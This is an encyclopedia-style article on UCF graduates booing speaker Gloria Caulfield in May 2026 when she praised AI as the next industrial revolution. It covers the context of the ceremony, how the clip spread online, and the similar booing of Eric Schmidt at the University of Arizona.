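# The booing of Gloria Caulfield over AI at the University of Central Florida, May 2026

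## The ceremony, the speaker and the graduates

On May 8, 2026, Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the Orlando property developer Tavistock Development Company, gave a commencement address to graduates in the arts, humanities and communication at the University of Central Florida (UCF). When she called artificial intelligence (AI) "the next industrial revolution," many of the graduates booed, almost immediately according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). A short video clip of the booing spread online over the following days, and news outlets well beyond Florida covered it.

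Commencement is the American name for a university's degree ceremony, and the commencement address is a speech given there by an invited guest. By custom, the guest congratulates the graduates, acknowledges their families and offers some advice about the life ahead. The graduates usually have little say in who speaks, and they cannot easily walk out because the address tends to come before the degrees. UCF's official program, *Spring Commencement* (2026), lists the address after the president's welcome and remarks from a student leader, and before the conferral of degrees, in a ceremony of about two hours. The organizers recommend congratulating graduates with applause, since other methods may keep people nearby from hearing the next name.

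### Six ceremonies, six speakers

UCF has more than 70,000 students and cannot fit a whole graduating class into one ceremony. For spring 2026, it announced nearly 10,000 degrees across six ceremonies, three on Friday, May 8, and three on Saturday, May 9, with the graduates divided by college. (Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her* gives a slightly higher figure of more than 10,000 students, citing the local television station WESH.) All six took place in the Addition Financial Arena, the basketball arena on the main campus.

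Caulfield spoke at the third ceremony, at 7 p.m. on the Friday, to the College of Arts and Humanities and the Nicholson School of Communication and Media. According to the venue's schedule, Addition Financial Arena's *UCF Spring Commencement*, doors opened at 6 p.m. and the procession began at 6:30. The arena does not admit whistles, air horns or megaphones, and at UCF's ceremonies it also bars signs larger than a sheet of letter paper, so anyone who objected to a speaker had few ways to show it other than by voice. Each graduate could collect five guest tickets. Relatives without a ticket could watch a simulcast elsewhere on campus, and UCF streamed every ceremony on YouTube. The clip that later circulated came from UCF's recording.

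The other five speakers were Barry Miller, president of the hedge fund manager Voloridge Investment Management, for business and hospitality; Brian Adams, chief executive of the Central Florida division of the hospital system AdventHealth, for medicine, nursing and the health professions; Barbara Gellman-Danley, president of the Higher Learning Commission, which accredits colleges, for education and community innovation; Major General James Smith of the US Space Force, for the sciences; and Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, for engineering and computer science. UCF described the six as leaders from "some of Central Florida's most influential industries."

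Most of the speakers worked in fields related to those of the graduates they addressed. A financier spoke to the business graduates, a hospital executive to the nurses, and a computer scientist to the engineers. The exception was the Friday evening ceremony, which included graduates in the arts and media. Judging by UCF's biographies, none of the six speakers had made a career in those fields. When UCF announced the speakers, it did not explain how it had matched them with audiences or why it had invited Caulfield in particular.

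UCF probably invited Caulfield well before the spring. *Want to Avoid a Commencement Kerfuffle?* (Merrill and Hass, 2026), which advises university leaders, points out that commencement controversies make headlines in May but stem from decisions universities make months earlier. It likens choosing a speaker to a high-wire act, because in a polarized time any choice might offend someone. That warning concerns the choice of person, but the trouble at UCF began with a subject, AI, and there is no sign that anyone objected to Caulfield before she raised it.

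### Gloria Caulfield and Tavistock

Caulfield is vice president of strategic alliances at Tavistock Development Company, part of the investment company Tavistock Group. The developer's main project in Orlando is Lake Nona, a planned community of about 7,000 acres near the international airport. It has homes, businesses and a cluster of hospitals and research buildings that its promoters call Medical City. The developer says Caulfield oversees Lake Nona's business development and its health and medical partnerships, with the aim of bringing in research and technology that help people live longer, healthier lives.

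She is also the chief architect and executive director of the Lake Nona Impact Forum, which each year invites people who work on new ideas in health to Lake Nona. The team that runs it is called the Lake Nona Institute. ClickOrlando's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) calls her the institute's president, while an earlier profile, WELL's *Gloria Caulfield*, calls her its executive director. All five people listed on the forum's team page hold posts at Tavistock Development Company.

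Before joining Tavistock, she worked for a consulting group that looked for new sources of revenue for healthcare systems. Before that, she was senior executive director for community development at AdventHealth. (Brian Adams, who had spoken to the nursing and medical graduates that same afternoon, runs AdventHealth in Central Florida.) The Org's *Gloria Caulfield*, a business directory page and not a strong source, dates her hospital career from 1990 to 2008 and her arrival at Tavistock to 2011. It also lists her University of Arizona degree as business administration, with a concentration in marketing. UCF and Tavistock confirm the university but not the subject.

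Caulfield's career has been in marketing, healthcare and property. The biographies mention no work at a company that develops AI, and UCF did not introduce her as an authority on it. She approached the subject as a business executive whose work includes trying to attract companies with new technology.

Her employer has long had ties to the university. In 2005, when UCF was planning a medical school, Joe Lewis, the British investor behind Tavistock Group, offered land for it at Lake Nona. UCF's *Fireworks, Festivities Highlight Medical School Grand Opening* puts the gift at 50 acres and a $12.5 million challenge grant, meant to draw matching donations, toward the school's first teaching building. A trade report, *Developer Pledges Nearly $21M for New Med School* (2005), valued the land at $160,000 an acre, or about $8 million. University officials confirmed to its reporter that the gift was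 the largest of its kind in the school's history.

The donated land at Lake Nona gave UCF a site for the medical school it lacked and gave Tavistock Group, which had thousands of acres to fill, an anchor for its development. Florida Trend's *The Keys to Medical City* describes Tavistock as working for long-term gain there, partly by donating land, including a site for the Burnham research institute. John Hitt, UCF's president in those years, told the magazine that the university's decision to put its medical school, nursing school and health research at Lake Nona "made possible the whole concept of the Medical City."

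The connection has grown since then. UCF's trustees later approved paying $15.1 million for the land next to the donated site. In 2018 the city, the county and the trustees agreed to transfer a research building at Lake Nona to the university for use as a cancer center. According to Orange County's *Historic Agreement Ushers in New Era for UCF, Lake Nona Medical City* (2018), the project would also return $50 million that local governments and the developer had invested. UCF and the hospital company HCA Healthcare opened a teaching hospital beside the medical school, and the university chose the original 50 acres for a new nursing college building.

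Caulfield's company, Tavistock, had been a benefactor and neighbor of the university for two decades, and her own work on health partnerships is closely related to what UCF does at Lake Nona. None of these documents supports the conclusion that Tavistock's gift secured her invitation. The university openly mentions such links when it wants to honor them. Its biography of Barry Miller, the business college's speaker, emphasizes the $50 million he had given that same spring, the largest gift in UCF's history. Its biography of Caulfield covers her work in health at length without mentioning Tavistock's donations.

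### The graduates

News reports tended to call the audience arts and humanities students, or simply humanities students, which was true of only about half of them. Graduates of the Nicholson School, which trains journalists, filmmakers, advertisers, game designers and media production managers, slightly outnumbered those of the College of Arts and Humanities. The school belongs to the College of Sciences, but UCF's *Spring 2026 Commencement* directs its graduates to the Friday evening ceremony instead of the science one.

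UCF published no attendance figure for the ceremony, but its program lists every candidate by major. For this ceremony it has roughly 1,500 bachelor's entries, about 700 from Arts and Humanities and 790 from the Nicholson School. The number of graduates present is a little uncertain because students with two majors appear twice, master's and doctoral candidates are not included in that count, and some candidates always stay away. The count is still good enough to rule out the claim in 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'* that Caulfield faced "thousands of booing graduates." There may well have been thousands of people in the audience, since each graduate had five guest tickets, and "the crowd" in news reports could include several times as many relatives as graduates.

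Most of the graduates had learned to make things for a screen or a page, many of them with software, and hoped to do so for a living. Game design was the largest major, with about 180 names, followed by communication with about 170, film with about 130 and animation with about 100. More than 80 students had taken creative writing, and graphic design and advertising and public relations had about 65 each. About 40 had studied architecture and about 30 journalism. The traditional humanities had smaller numbers, with fewer than 60 students in history and a dozen in philosophy. FOX 35 Orlando's *UCF graduates boo commencement speaker over AI remarks* describes graduates heading for creative fields such as writing, music and animation, which is fair, though only about 30 had studied music.

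UCF had encouraged the hope. Its announcement of the ceremonies listed "digital and emerging media" among the in-demand fields for which it prepares students, alongside engineering, computer science and nursing. In the program, UCF reported that its bachelor's graduates earn on average $25,500 a year more than Floridians with a high school diploma, and that the annualized return on the cost of the degree is 23.4 percent. Those figures are averages across all subjects, so an animator could not rely on them as a forecast. They appeared near the front of the program, close to a letter in which the president, Alexander Cartwright, told the class that it was graduating "in a time of rising opportunity."

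This class differed from earlier ones in its timing. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to requests that are usually in ordinary language. Its developers train it on vast amounts of existing work, much of it by human writers, artists and programmers, until it can produce new material with the same patterns. Artificial intelligence is a much broader term that also covers programs that read medical scans or forecast storms, which are closer to the uses someone in Caulfield's line of work would encounter. For a graphic designer or copywriter, generative AI is the kind that matters, because it produces the same sort of work they do.

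A student who finished a four-year degree in May 2026 would have started in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that made generative AI familiar to the public, on November 30. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had reached the public only that summer. Students on this timetable chose their university, and in many cases their field, before ChatGPT existed, then spent nearly three and a half years of college with it available. Dillon Delaney, one of the graduates at the ceremony, was 22, which fits this timetable, and had majored in digital media and minored in computer science (Florida Trend, 2026). Not all the graduates followed it, since transfer students and older students arrive at other points.

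## What Caulfield said and how the crowd answered

Caulfield spoke for about 11 minutes, and the clip that made the speech famous covers about two of them. UCF's recording of the ceremony includes the whole speech, which Mediaite says starts around 1 hour 15 minutes in. Boing Boing's *Clueless graduation speaker astonished to find that media students hate AI* (2026) puts the start a minute later and the beginning of the AI passage at 1 hour 21 minutes, so she spoke for five or six minutes before turning to AI. Chloe Greenberg, who covered the speech for the newspaper Orlando Weekly, puts the length of the AI passage at about three minutes, which leaves two or three for the close.

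### The first six minutes

Caulfield began by thanking the university staff for having her, according to the video game site Kotaku (2026). Knight News, a news site that covers UCF, quotes her as encouraging the graduates to "soak in this experience" and says everything was going smoothly at this point.

She then said that her work had put her in contact with some of the "most prolific leaders and innovators of our time." Shibu (2026), in *She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech*, names Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon; Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx; and the former presidents George W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Greenberg adds the skier Lindsey Vonn and the basketball player Magic Johnson. A graduate whom Greenberg interviewed also complained of having to hear about Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks.

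Caulfield argued that these people had once been dreamers, like the graduates in front of her. In Shibu's summary, they had found their passions early, stayed committed to them and not let fear hold them back. She spent the most time on Bezos. She said that in high school he had dreamed of going to space, and that years later he got there through Blue Origin, the spaceflight company he founded.

Reporters disagree about whether she was already losing the audience. The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that she had lost some of the crowd by praising wealthy corporate leaders. Knight News says the speech continued without issue. Both could be right if the people who disliked the Bezos story kept quiet. "We weren't, like, booing or anything from the start," Alexander Rose Tyson, a 22-year-old animation graduate, told the Times.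 The evidence of earlier discontent is weaker than the evidence of the booing because it comes from interviews after the ceremony, when graduates already knew how the speech had gone.

After talking about Bezos, Caulfield described theater, music and art as medicine and cited research that they are critical to human health, Knight News reports. The report does not identify the research. Most other coverage omits this part of the speech, although it was the part that most clearly suited these graduates and came from the field Caulfield knows best. It would not have reassured anyone about work, though, because in Knight News's account she praised the arts for their health benefits and did not discuss how anyone might make a living from them.

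### The exchange over AI

Caulfield talked about change in general before turning to AI. "We are living in a time of profound change," she said, and added that this was an understatement. She called change "very exciting" but said it could also be "daunting." Then she said, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution." The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machines and factories that began in eighteenth-century Britain, and speakers often use the phrase for any technology they expect to change how most people work.

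The booing seems to have built up over a few seconds. 404 Media describes murmurs in the crowd, a pause from Caulfield and then an eruption of boos. In Mediaite's account, the boos began as she was finishing her sentence and grew louder as she turned around. Tyson remembered it as a collective "This sucks" and did not think any one person had started it.

Caulfield laughed nervously, stepped back from the lectern and turned to the people behind her. "What happened?" she asked. She was looking to the university leaders on stage, according to an Orlando Sentinel report carried by the Miami Herald as *UCF graduates boo 'tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*. UCF's program lists 20 other people for the platform that evening, including the president, the provost, the dean of arts and humanities and the dean of sciences. None of the reports mentions any of them stepping in.

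Around this point, someone in the crowd yelled "AI sucks!" Caulfield turned back to the audience, smiling, according to Shibu, and said, "Okay, I struck a chord. May I finish?"

The noise dropped and she went on, "Only a few years ago, AI was not a factor in our lives." Loud cheers and applause interrupted her. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Graduation Speaker Shocked When She’s Loudly Booed by Students*, describes graduates raising their hands. The cheering seems to have surprised Caulfield as much as the boos had. "Okay. All right," she said. "We've got a bipolar topic here, I see." She resumed with "now AI capabilities are in the palm of our hands," and the crowd booed again. "Oh, I love it," she said. "Passion, let's go." She then returned to her prepared remarks.

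The crowd cheered the first half of a contrast Caulfield was drawing between a recent past without AI and a present in which anyone with a phone can use it. A speaker would normally expect no reaction at that point, but many in the audience heard the line as good news. After that, it is not surprising that they booed again when she turned to the present.

### One opinion, heard three times

Caulfield's phrase "bipolar topic" suggests that she thought the room was divided over AI. Two local newsrooms came to similar conclusions. The television station News 6, whose staff had reviewed the full speech, wrote on its website, ClickOrlando, that she had acknowledged a "divided reaction." FOX 35 Orlando reported that the reaction "softened" when she mentioned the years before AI.

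Both readings are probably wrong. The crowd booed when Caulfield announced the rise of AI, cheered when she recalled its absence, and booed when she said that it was now everywhere. These are the reactions you would expect from people who simply want less AI. Kotaku and Harrison Dupré both make this argument. Kotaku points out that people about to look for work can boo a technology that might replace them and applaud a time when they did not have to worry about it. Harrison Dupré says that the crowd was cheering the memory of a world before ChatGPT.

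The crowd does not seem to have been divided. At none of the three points do the reports describe some people cheering while others booed, either over the next industrial revolution or over the line about life before AI. The cheers for that line don't suggest that the crowd was softening, because the boos resumed as soon as she returned to the present.

Caulfield had only a second or two to make sense of what she was hearing, and applause straight after boos is confusing from a stage. She called the topic bipolar, not the audience, and may only have meant that people hold opposite views on AI, as she and much of her audience did. Kotaku took the word in its loose everyday sense, borrowed from the psychiatric diagnosis, to mean that the response was inconsistent. Caulfield did not return a voicemail from News 6, so her own explanation is missing.

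### The argument after the interruption

Harrison Dupré wrote about the two-minute clip, and her account of the speech ends at "Passion." By then Caulfield had stated her view of AI but had barely begun to argue for it, so people who saw only the clip would have missed the argument that followed.

Caulfield recalled the time of her own graduation, when, Shibu reports, the internet was emerging and cellphones were becoming smaller and more common. Greenberg adds email, and The Blaze's *Commencement speaker praises AI and globalism* (2026) adds text messages. She seems to have expected the young graduates to find this quaint, because she asked them for no "giggles."

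"We had no idea how any of these technologies would impact the world," Caulfield said. People had felt "some of the same trepidations and concerns we are now facing." But she said the technologies had turned out to be "a game-changer for global economic development" and had led to "new businesses that never existed," citing Apple, Google and Meta.

Describing herself as an optimist, Caulfield concluded that AI "alongside human intelligence" had "the potential to help us solve some of humanity's greatest problems." She added that many of the graduates would "play a role in making this happen."

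This is an argument from analogy. People were afraid of the internet and the cellphone when they were new and could not have known how they would turn out, but in her view the results were mostly good. People are afraid of AI in much the same way, so they have reason to hope that it will turn out well too. The argument depends on whether AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter. She offered no separate evidence about AI itself in the passages that reporters quoted.

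Her conclusion was much more cautious than the sentence that drew the boos. She had stated flatly that the rise of AI is the next industrial revolution, but by the end she said only that AI, together with people, had "the potential" to help with "some" problems. In the quoted passages, she neither promises that nobody will lose a job nor tells artists to let software do their work. The Star describes this later part as more conciliatory, but it may not have been a concession to the crowd. Mediaite says she had gone back to prepared remarks, and the optimistic line follows naturally from the comparison before it, so she could well have written it before she knew anyone would boo.

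How much Caulfield said about jobs is less clear than the coverage suggests. Shibu writes that she recalled similar fears, in her youth, of technology taking over jobs, and Kotaku presents the job market as her whole thesis. But the sentences they and others quote are about "trepidations and concerns," economic development and new businesses, and none contains the word "jobs." She may have used it in a sentence that nobody quoted. If she did not, she touched only indirectly on the subject that graduates most often raised with reporters afterward.

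She also spoke of AI as though it were a single thing. She works on health partnerships, so for her "humanity's greatest problems" would probably include disease, while the animators, designers and writers in the audience were more likely to think of generative AI. This is a guess, but it would help explain why she was astonished at the response to an idea she took to be hopeful and fairly ordinary.

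The crowd was subdued for the rest of the speech, according to The Blaze. Near the end, Caulfield stressed the importance of communication to the Nicholson School graduates. Knight News reports that she then called AI an industrial revolution for the third time and finished. It mentions no boos this time.

On Instagram, Caulfield later called the ceremony "an extraordinary evening" and said she was "humbled" to have spent it "igniting optimism and potential in our future leaders." She did not mention the booing in the parts Kotaku quotes.

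### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main order of events, and many describe Caulfield as surprised. Fortune's *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (2026), for example, describes the boos as erupting "to her surprise." The accounts differ in small details, mostly because reporters were transcribing a noisy recording or shortening it.

News outlets differ on the wording of the sentence that set off the booing. Most accounts, including those of Fortune, Mediaite, Knight News and The Star, include the phrase "The rise of artificial intelligence." ClickOrlando omits "The rise of" from its direct quotation. Boing Boing has Caulfield calling AI the "new" industrial revolution, which looks like a mistake.

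Outlets differ slightly on her first words after the boos. Mediaite has "Whew! What happened?" while 404 Media and The Blaze have "Oh, what happened?" The Star and the Miami Herald give only the question. Michigan Public omits it and goes directly from the boos to "OK, I struck a chord," which makes her sound quicker to recover than she was.

Accounts also differ on when the shout of "AI sucks!" came. Mediaite places it before "May I finish?" and 404 Media places it after. The order determines whether Caulfield asked to finish after hearing the insult or someone shouted it in reply to her request. 404 Media's headline material attributes the shout to "students," but the article itself attributes it to "someone," and Mediaite, Greenberg and Knight News all describe a single voice. In a minor difference, Harrison Dupré reverses the order of "I love it" and "Passion."

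Other differences are matters of interpretation. The Star writes that Caulfield looked over her shoulder "as if searching for an escape hatch." The look is observable, but the escape hatch is the reporter's idea of what she was thinking. The Blaze writes that she was "paralyzed," but in the same sentence she turns around and asks a question, and she was talking to the audience again moments later. The Blaze also presents the speech as a set of globalist talking points that mirror the policy of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The forum does promote the idea of a "fourth industrial revolution." But The Blaze doesn't quote Caulfield mentioning the forum, and people compare new technologies to the Industrial Revolution so often that the resemblance is poor evidence of where she got the comparison.

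Caulfield addressed only the Friday evening audience. Harrison Dupré calls her "this year's commencement speaker" at UCF and writes that the school's graduating students booed her, which a reader could easily take to mean the entire graduating class.

Nobody counted how many people booed. There were too few graduates in the arena to account for the "thousands" that 404 Media reported. Relatives may have joined in, but no report separates the graduates' booing from their guests'. The volume on the recording is a poor guide to the number, because a few hundred people can fill an arena with sound. The booing was loud and came from more than a handful of people, including Nicholson School graduates Ethan Lubin, who had studied media production, and Houda Eletr.

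Dillon Delaney, the digital media graduate, told the Sentinel that he did not boo but understood why others had. He called the speech "tone deaf" and compared it to watching a car crash. Not everyone who stayed quiet supported what Caulfield said, so even an exact count of the boos would not have shown how many people in the arena disagreed with her.

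## How the clip spread in the week before Eric Schmidt's speech

UCF streamed the Friday evening ceremony on YouTube, but the booing seems to have attracted little attention outside the arena for about two days. The earliest dated posts reproduced in news reports are from Sunday, May 10. By Wednesday, one post on X had more than 6 million views. On Friday, May 15, a week after Caulfield spoke, graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he talked about AI.

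### The first posts

*Florida University Students Boo Speaker Praising AI as the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* (Klinger-Meyers, 2026) traces the video to a TikTok user called Kennethudut. Harrison Dupré credits the same account for the picture at the top of her article. Neither gives the date of the TikTok post, and only Klinger-Meyers calls it the original. Someone else may have made the clip first, since cutting two minutes out of a public recording takes little effort.

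The video had reached X by May 10, when an account called LeisureTime TV posted it with a jibe about "the boomers using it to replace their jobs." That night Cabel Sasser, a software engineer, wrote on Bluesky that Caulfield's shock at having misjudged the room "feels instructive." Sasser added, "when you're inside the bubble, you think everybody else is. but everybody isn't." The copy of the post in Kotaku is time-stamped 2:11 a.m. on May 11 in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 10:11 p.m. on May 10 in Florida.

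The post that spread most widely came the next day from June Sternbach of the satirical newspaper The Onion. Sternbach attached the clip and wrote that people in technology had "genuinely not grappled with how many people despise them" and their products. The Orlando Sentinel quoted the post without naming its author and reported that it had more than 6 million views and 63,000 likes, in an article that the Miami Herald republished.

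X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if the person doesn't play the video, and it can count the same person more than once. So the number of people who watched Caulfield for two minutes must be well below 6 million. But Sternbach's post was only one of several with millions of views, according to Mediaite, and nobody seems to have added up those views or counted the ones on TikTok.

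Sasser and Sternbach drew different lessons from the same video, which supports Sasser's better. Sasser's remark was about Caulfield's surprise, which is visible in the recording, and would apply to a person in any business whose colleagues all think alike. Sternbach's was about the technology industry and how many people dislike it, but Caulfield works for a property developer, and the reaction in one Orlando arena is weak evidence of how widely an industry is disliked. Millions of people saw the clip under Sternbach's caption, which suggested that Caulfield represented an industry she does not work in.

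Most posts supported the graduates, and Mediaite describes the vast majority as highly critical of Caulfield. Klinger-Meyers quotes X users who claimed to have been at the ceremony, and one who joked that she had "probably" used AI to write the speech, but gives no sign of having checked their identities. A minority defended her. On the technology forum Slashdot, where a long extract from 404 Media drew 174 comments, a user wrote in one of the highest-rated replies that she was not wrong and that "the genie's not going back in the bottle." The Star also mentions commenters who thought people were punishing her for telling the truth.

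### What reporters added

404 Media reported the story on Monday, May 11. Unlike most people sharing the video, it went back to UCF's recording and transcribed what came next. The clip stops soon after Caulfield exclaims over the crowd's passion. In her next sentence, she said that AI was beginning to challenge all major sectors "to find their highest and best use." The phrase comes from property valuation, where it means the use that would make a piece of land worth the most. It was a natural phrase for an executive at a developer, but probably unfamiliar to most of the animators and film students listening.

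A few sentences later in the same transcript, she says that the internet and the cellphone had produced new businesses, "not to mention countless job opportunities." Other reports end the quotation a few words too early, at Apple, Google and Meta, which leaves the impression that she barely touched on work. She mentioned jobs only in passing and only in connection with earlier technologies, but Kotaku and Shibu were right to treat them as part of her argument. This remark is the most important thing missing from the clip, because many of the people who shared the clip thought she didn't care whether graduates would find work. Her answer may have been a poor one, but viewers of the clip couldn't judge it.

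The story reached general readers the same day. Feedbagel's *UCF Commencement Speaker Booed After AI Remarks During Graduation Ceremony* (2026), a summary of what appears to be a People magazine article, is timestamped 5:33 p.m. on May 11, less than 20 hours after Sasser's post. It describes Caulfield as one of six speakers at UCF's ceremonies, a detail that much of the coverage soon omitted.

The local newspaper Orlando Weekly interviewed several graduates, including Houda Eletr, who had booed and who called Caulfield a "corporate mouthpiece." Mediaite reprinted part of that interview, and Fox News later relied on Orlando Weekly for its account of the ceremony. Knight News worked from the stream and recounted the speech in order, including the praise of the arts that the clip omits.

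On Tuesday, May 12, the national broadcaster ABC News published the video as *UCF graduation speaker met with boos amid remarks on AI* (2026), with a one-sentence description and no interviews. The same day, News 6 published an interview on its website, ClickOrlando, with Madison Fuentes, a new creative writing graduate. She said that students could accept the existence of AI but feared it was taking work away from them. The station also ran an Instagram poll, in which about 88 percent of respondents chose "get it out of here" and 12 percent supported AI.

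News 6 described the result as mixed feelings, though the split was 88 to 12. Respondents were self-selected, and people who disliked AI had a fresh reason to answer. The station did not report how many people took part. The poll shows that many of the station's Instagram followers who responded were hostile to AI, but it doesn't measure the views of young people in general.

The Orlando Sentinel cited a stronger figure in its story on the evening of Wednesday, May 13. In a Pew Research Center survey from March, designed to represent the whole adult population, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Harrison Dupré added a Gallup finding that 48 percent of Generation Z, the age group of most of the graduates, thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits. In the business magazine Entrepreneur, also on Wednesday, Shibu linked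 the booing to a tough labor market.

With these additions, the story became as much about public opinion as about a speech. The surveys make the reaction at UCF less surprising, but they cannot explain it, because half the country is more concerned than excited about AI and audiences at other ceremonies did not boo. The interviews come closer to an explanation, though reporters mostly found people willing to criticize Caulfield by name. The Sentinel's Dillon Delaney, who disliked the speech but kept quiet during it, is an exception.

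Delaney is also the source for the clip's appearance on CNN. Friends in Alabama, his home state, had texted him that they saw it there. This is secondhand, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it, and it means CNN had shown the clip by Wednesday evening at the latest.

On Thursday, May 14, Fox News published a piece by a UCF graduate who thought Caulfield had had "a rough day at the podium." The business magazine Florida Trend made her words "What happened? Okay, I struck a chord" its quote of the day in *Who said that?* (2026). The seven-word quotation didn't mention AI, and it came from an 11-minute address that had already been cut to a two-minute clip.

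The New York Times gave some of the background. Its article, which The Star reprinted on May 18, describes a dispute at UCF in April over a class called "Art of AI." Some students feared that such teaching would come at the expense of technical and artistic skills, and a student newspaper, The Charge, had covered the argument. AI had been a contentious subject on campus for at least a month before Caulfield arrived, though people elsewhere could easily take the booing for a sudden outburst.

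### Caulfield, Tavistock and the university

Caulfield's only known public comment is an Instagram post in which she called the ceremony extraordinary and said she was humbled to have taken part. The post would look like an ordinary thank-you from a guest speaker if she wrote it on the night of May 8 or the next morning, but like a decision to ignore the booing if she wrote it after millions of people had watched the clip.

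Kotaku quotes Caulfield's Instagram post without a date. The article introduces it with "Nevertheless," which suggests that she was responding to the criticism, but that is the writer's framing. Kotaku also reproduces Sasser's message, so the article was published no earlier than the night of May 10, and Caulfield could have posted at any time between the ceremony and then, or somewhat later. The post sounds as if she wrote it soon after the event, but the wording alone doesn't establish the date. It would be unfair to criticize her for brushing off the reaction, because she may not yet have known that anyone outside the arena had seen it.

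Caulfield did not return a voicemail from News 6. Tavistock did not reply to an email from the Sentinel asking for comment from her, or to requests from The New York Times. Neither she nor the company appears to have made a statement since. Private people who are being attacked online are often advised to say nothing, because any answer gives reporters a new story, so her silence does not show whether she regretted the speech or stood by it.

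News 6 asked UCF, which had invited Caulfield, whether anyone reviews commencement speeches before the ceremony and what message the university had for students entering a workforce that increasingly uses AI. The station's article contains no answer to either question. UCF's media office did not respond to the Sentinel's request for comment on the reaction.

If UCF reads speeches in advance, somebody there saw the line about the next industrial revolution and either expected no trouble or decided to leave it in. If it does not, perhaps nobody who knew about the April dispute warned Caulfield. There is no sign that the university has since announced a change in how it prepares speakers.

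Other universities were more willing to comment. Marquette University in Milwaukee had also faced complaints about its choice of speaker, and its communications director explained the decision to Dave Lee, a technology columnist at Bloomberg. The University of Arizona defended its invitation to Schmidt in a written statement but avoided the hardest questions about him.

### Schmidt at the University of Arizona

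The University of Arizona (2026) announced Schmidt as its speaker on April 20, more than two weeks before the ceremony at UCF. AI was an obvious subject for him. He had led Google from 2001 to 2011, and a science foundation he started with his wife was working with the university on a space telescope.

Lee's column of May 13, published in Bermuda as The Royal Gazette's *AI the unwanted guest at graduation ceremonies* (2026), opens with Caulfield and then lists technology leaders who had yet to speak that season, including Schmidt. Lee wrote that these speakers would hope to do as well as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had been well received at Carnegie Mellon University the previous weekend. He did not predict that graduates would boo Schmidt.

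Schmidt spoke to about 10,000 graduates in the university's football stadium on the evening of Friday, May 15. (The university's announcement and Michigan Public both give that date, but SiliconANGLE puts the speech on Sunday.) He began with a short history of personal computing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026), the mood changed when he reached AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

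Tribune Chronicle's *Graduates boo pep talks on AI at college commencements* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the booing as growing while Schmidt said AI would touch every profession, classroom and relationship. "I can hear you," he told the graduates. He said he understood their generation's fear "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating." They booed again when he said AI would shape the world regardless, so the question was whether they would help shape AI. Aftermath (2026) quotes his advice that when someone offers you a seat on a rocket ship, "you do not ask which seat, you just get on."

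Schmidt probably expected at least some unease, although Aftermath says that he, like Caulfield, was not expecting the response. His passage about fear, which Gizmodo's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Fails to Read Room on AI* quotes at greater length, also mentions the climate and fractured politics, and it reads like prepared text. Aftermath also contrasts Caulfield's flustered good humor with what it calls Schmidt's smug smile, but that is a matter of opinion. Caulfield compared present worries with those of her youth only after the boos, whereas Schmidt named the graduates' fears directly and they still booed him repeatedly.

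Part of the reason is that many students had wanted Schmidt removed as speaker before the speech. In November 2025, Michelle Ritter, a former girlfriend and business partner, had filed a lawsuit accusing him of sexual assault and harassment. His attorney called the claims "false and defamatory," and a judge sent the case to private arbitration in March. Student groups began circulating a petition on April 28, and it had 850 signatures by May 6, according to the Arizona Daily Star (2026). *Immediate Removal of Eric Schmidt as the UA 2026 Commencement Speaker* (2026) also asked the university to withhold his honorary degree and cut financial ties with his company.

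The groups also raised a weaker objection, that Schmidt appeared in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper, reviewed the evidence and found that Epstein's circle had invited Schmidt to dinners and parties, but that it was unclear how many he had attended, if any.

By the week of the ceremony, the petition had more than 1,260 signatures, and the organizers had planned a protest. A second Arizona Daily Star (2026) article quotes their call for people to turn their backs when Schmidt came on "and/or boo." Their stated reason, which did not involve AI, was that the university should not give a platform to someone they regarded as an abuser.

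Some of the noise was therefore about Schmidt himself. Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old graduate on her way to law school, told the Associated Press that people sitting near her had yelled "Epstein files!" She objected to the content of the speech too, calling it "the longest Gemini ad ever," after Google's AI model. She said the university discouraged students from using AI and penalized them for it, then had a champion of AI address them. The boos also grew when Schmidt talked about AI, which suggests the lawsuit was not the only grievance. No one can say how many people booed for which reason, and many may have had both.

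### Whether one booing led to another

Slate's Nitish Pahwa wrote that students across the country were eager to drown out anyone who mentioned AI, and that this first happened at UCF. The article appeared in Italy as *Stufi di sentir parlare di intelligenza artificiale* (Pahwa, 2026). The UCF booing does seem to have come first, since none of the other reported cases that season is earlier than May 8, but that doesn't show that it set off the others.

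The best evidence against a chain reaction is that graduates at two other universities booed speakers on Saturday, May 9, the day after Caulfield spoke and the day before the earliest dated posts of the UCF clip. Graduates at Middle Tennessee State University booed a record executive who told them that AI was rewriting music production, and some at Marquette booed an AI executive from Adobe. A few people in Tennessee or Wisconsin could have seen the livestream or an early copy on TikTok, but hardly enough to move a crowd. Marquette students had also been complaining about their speaker since the university announced him months earlier. The likeliest explanation for three such similar reactions within about a day is that the audiences already shared a dislike of AI.

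Arizona is a harder case because the clip spread early enough to have influenced students there. By May 15 it had been on X for five days and on national television for at least two, and it was most likely to interest people of graduating age. Some Arizona students must have seen it. They would have learned that a crowd could boo a speaker over AI, that nothing happened to those who did, and that many people online would applaud them. It is reasonable to think this made a few students bolder.

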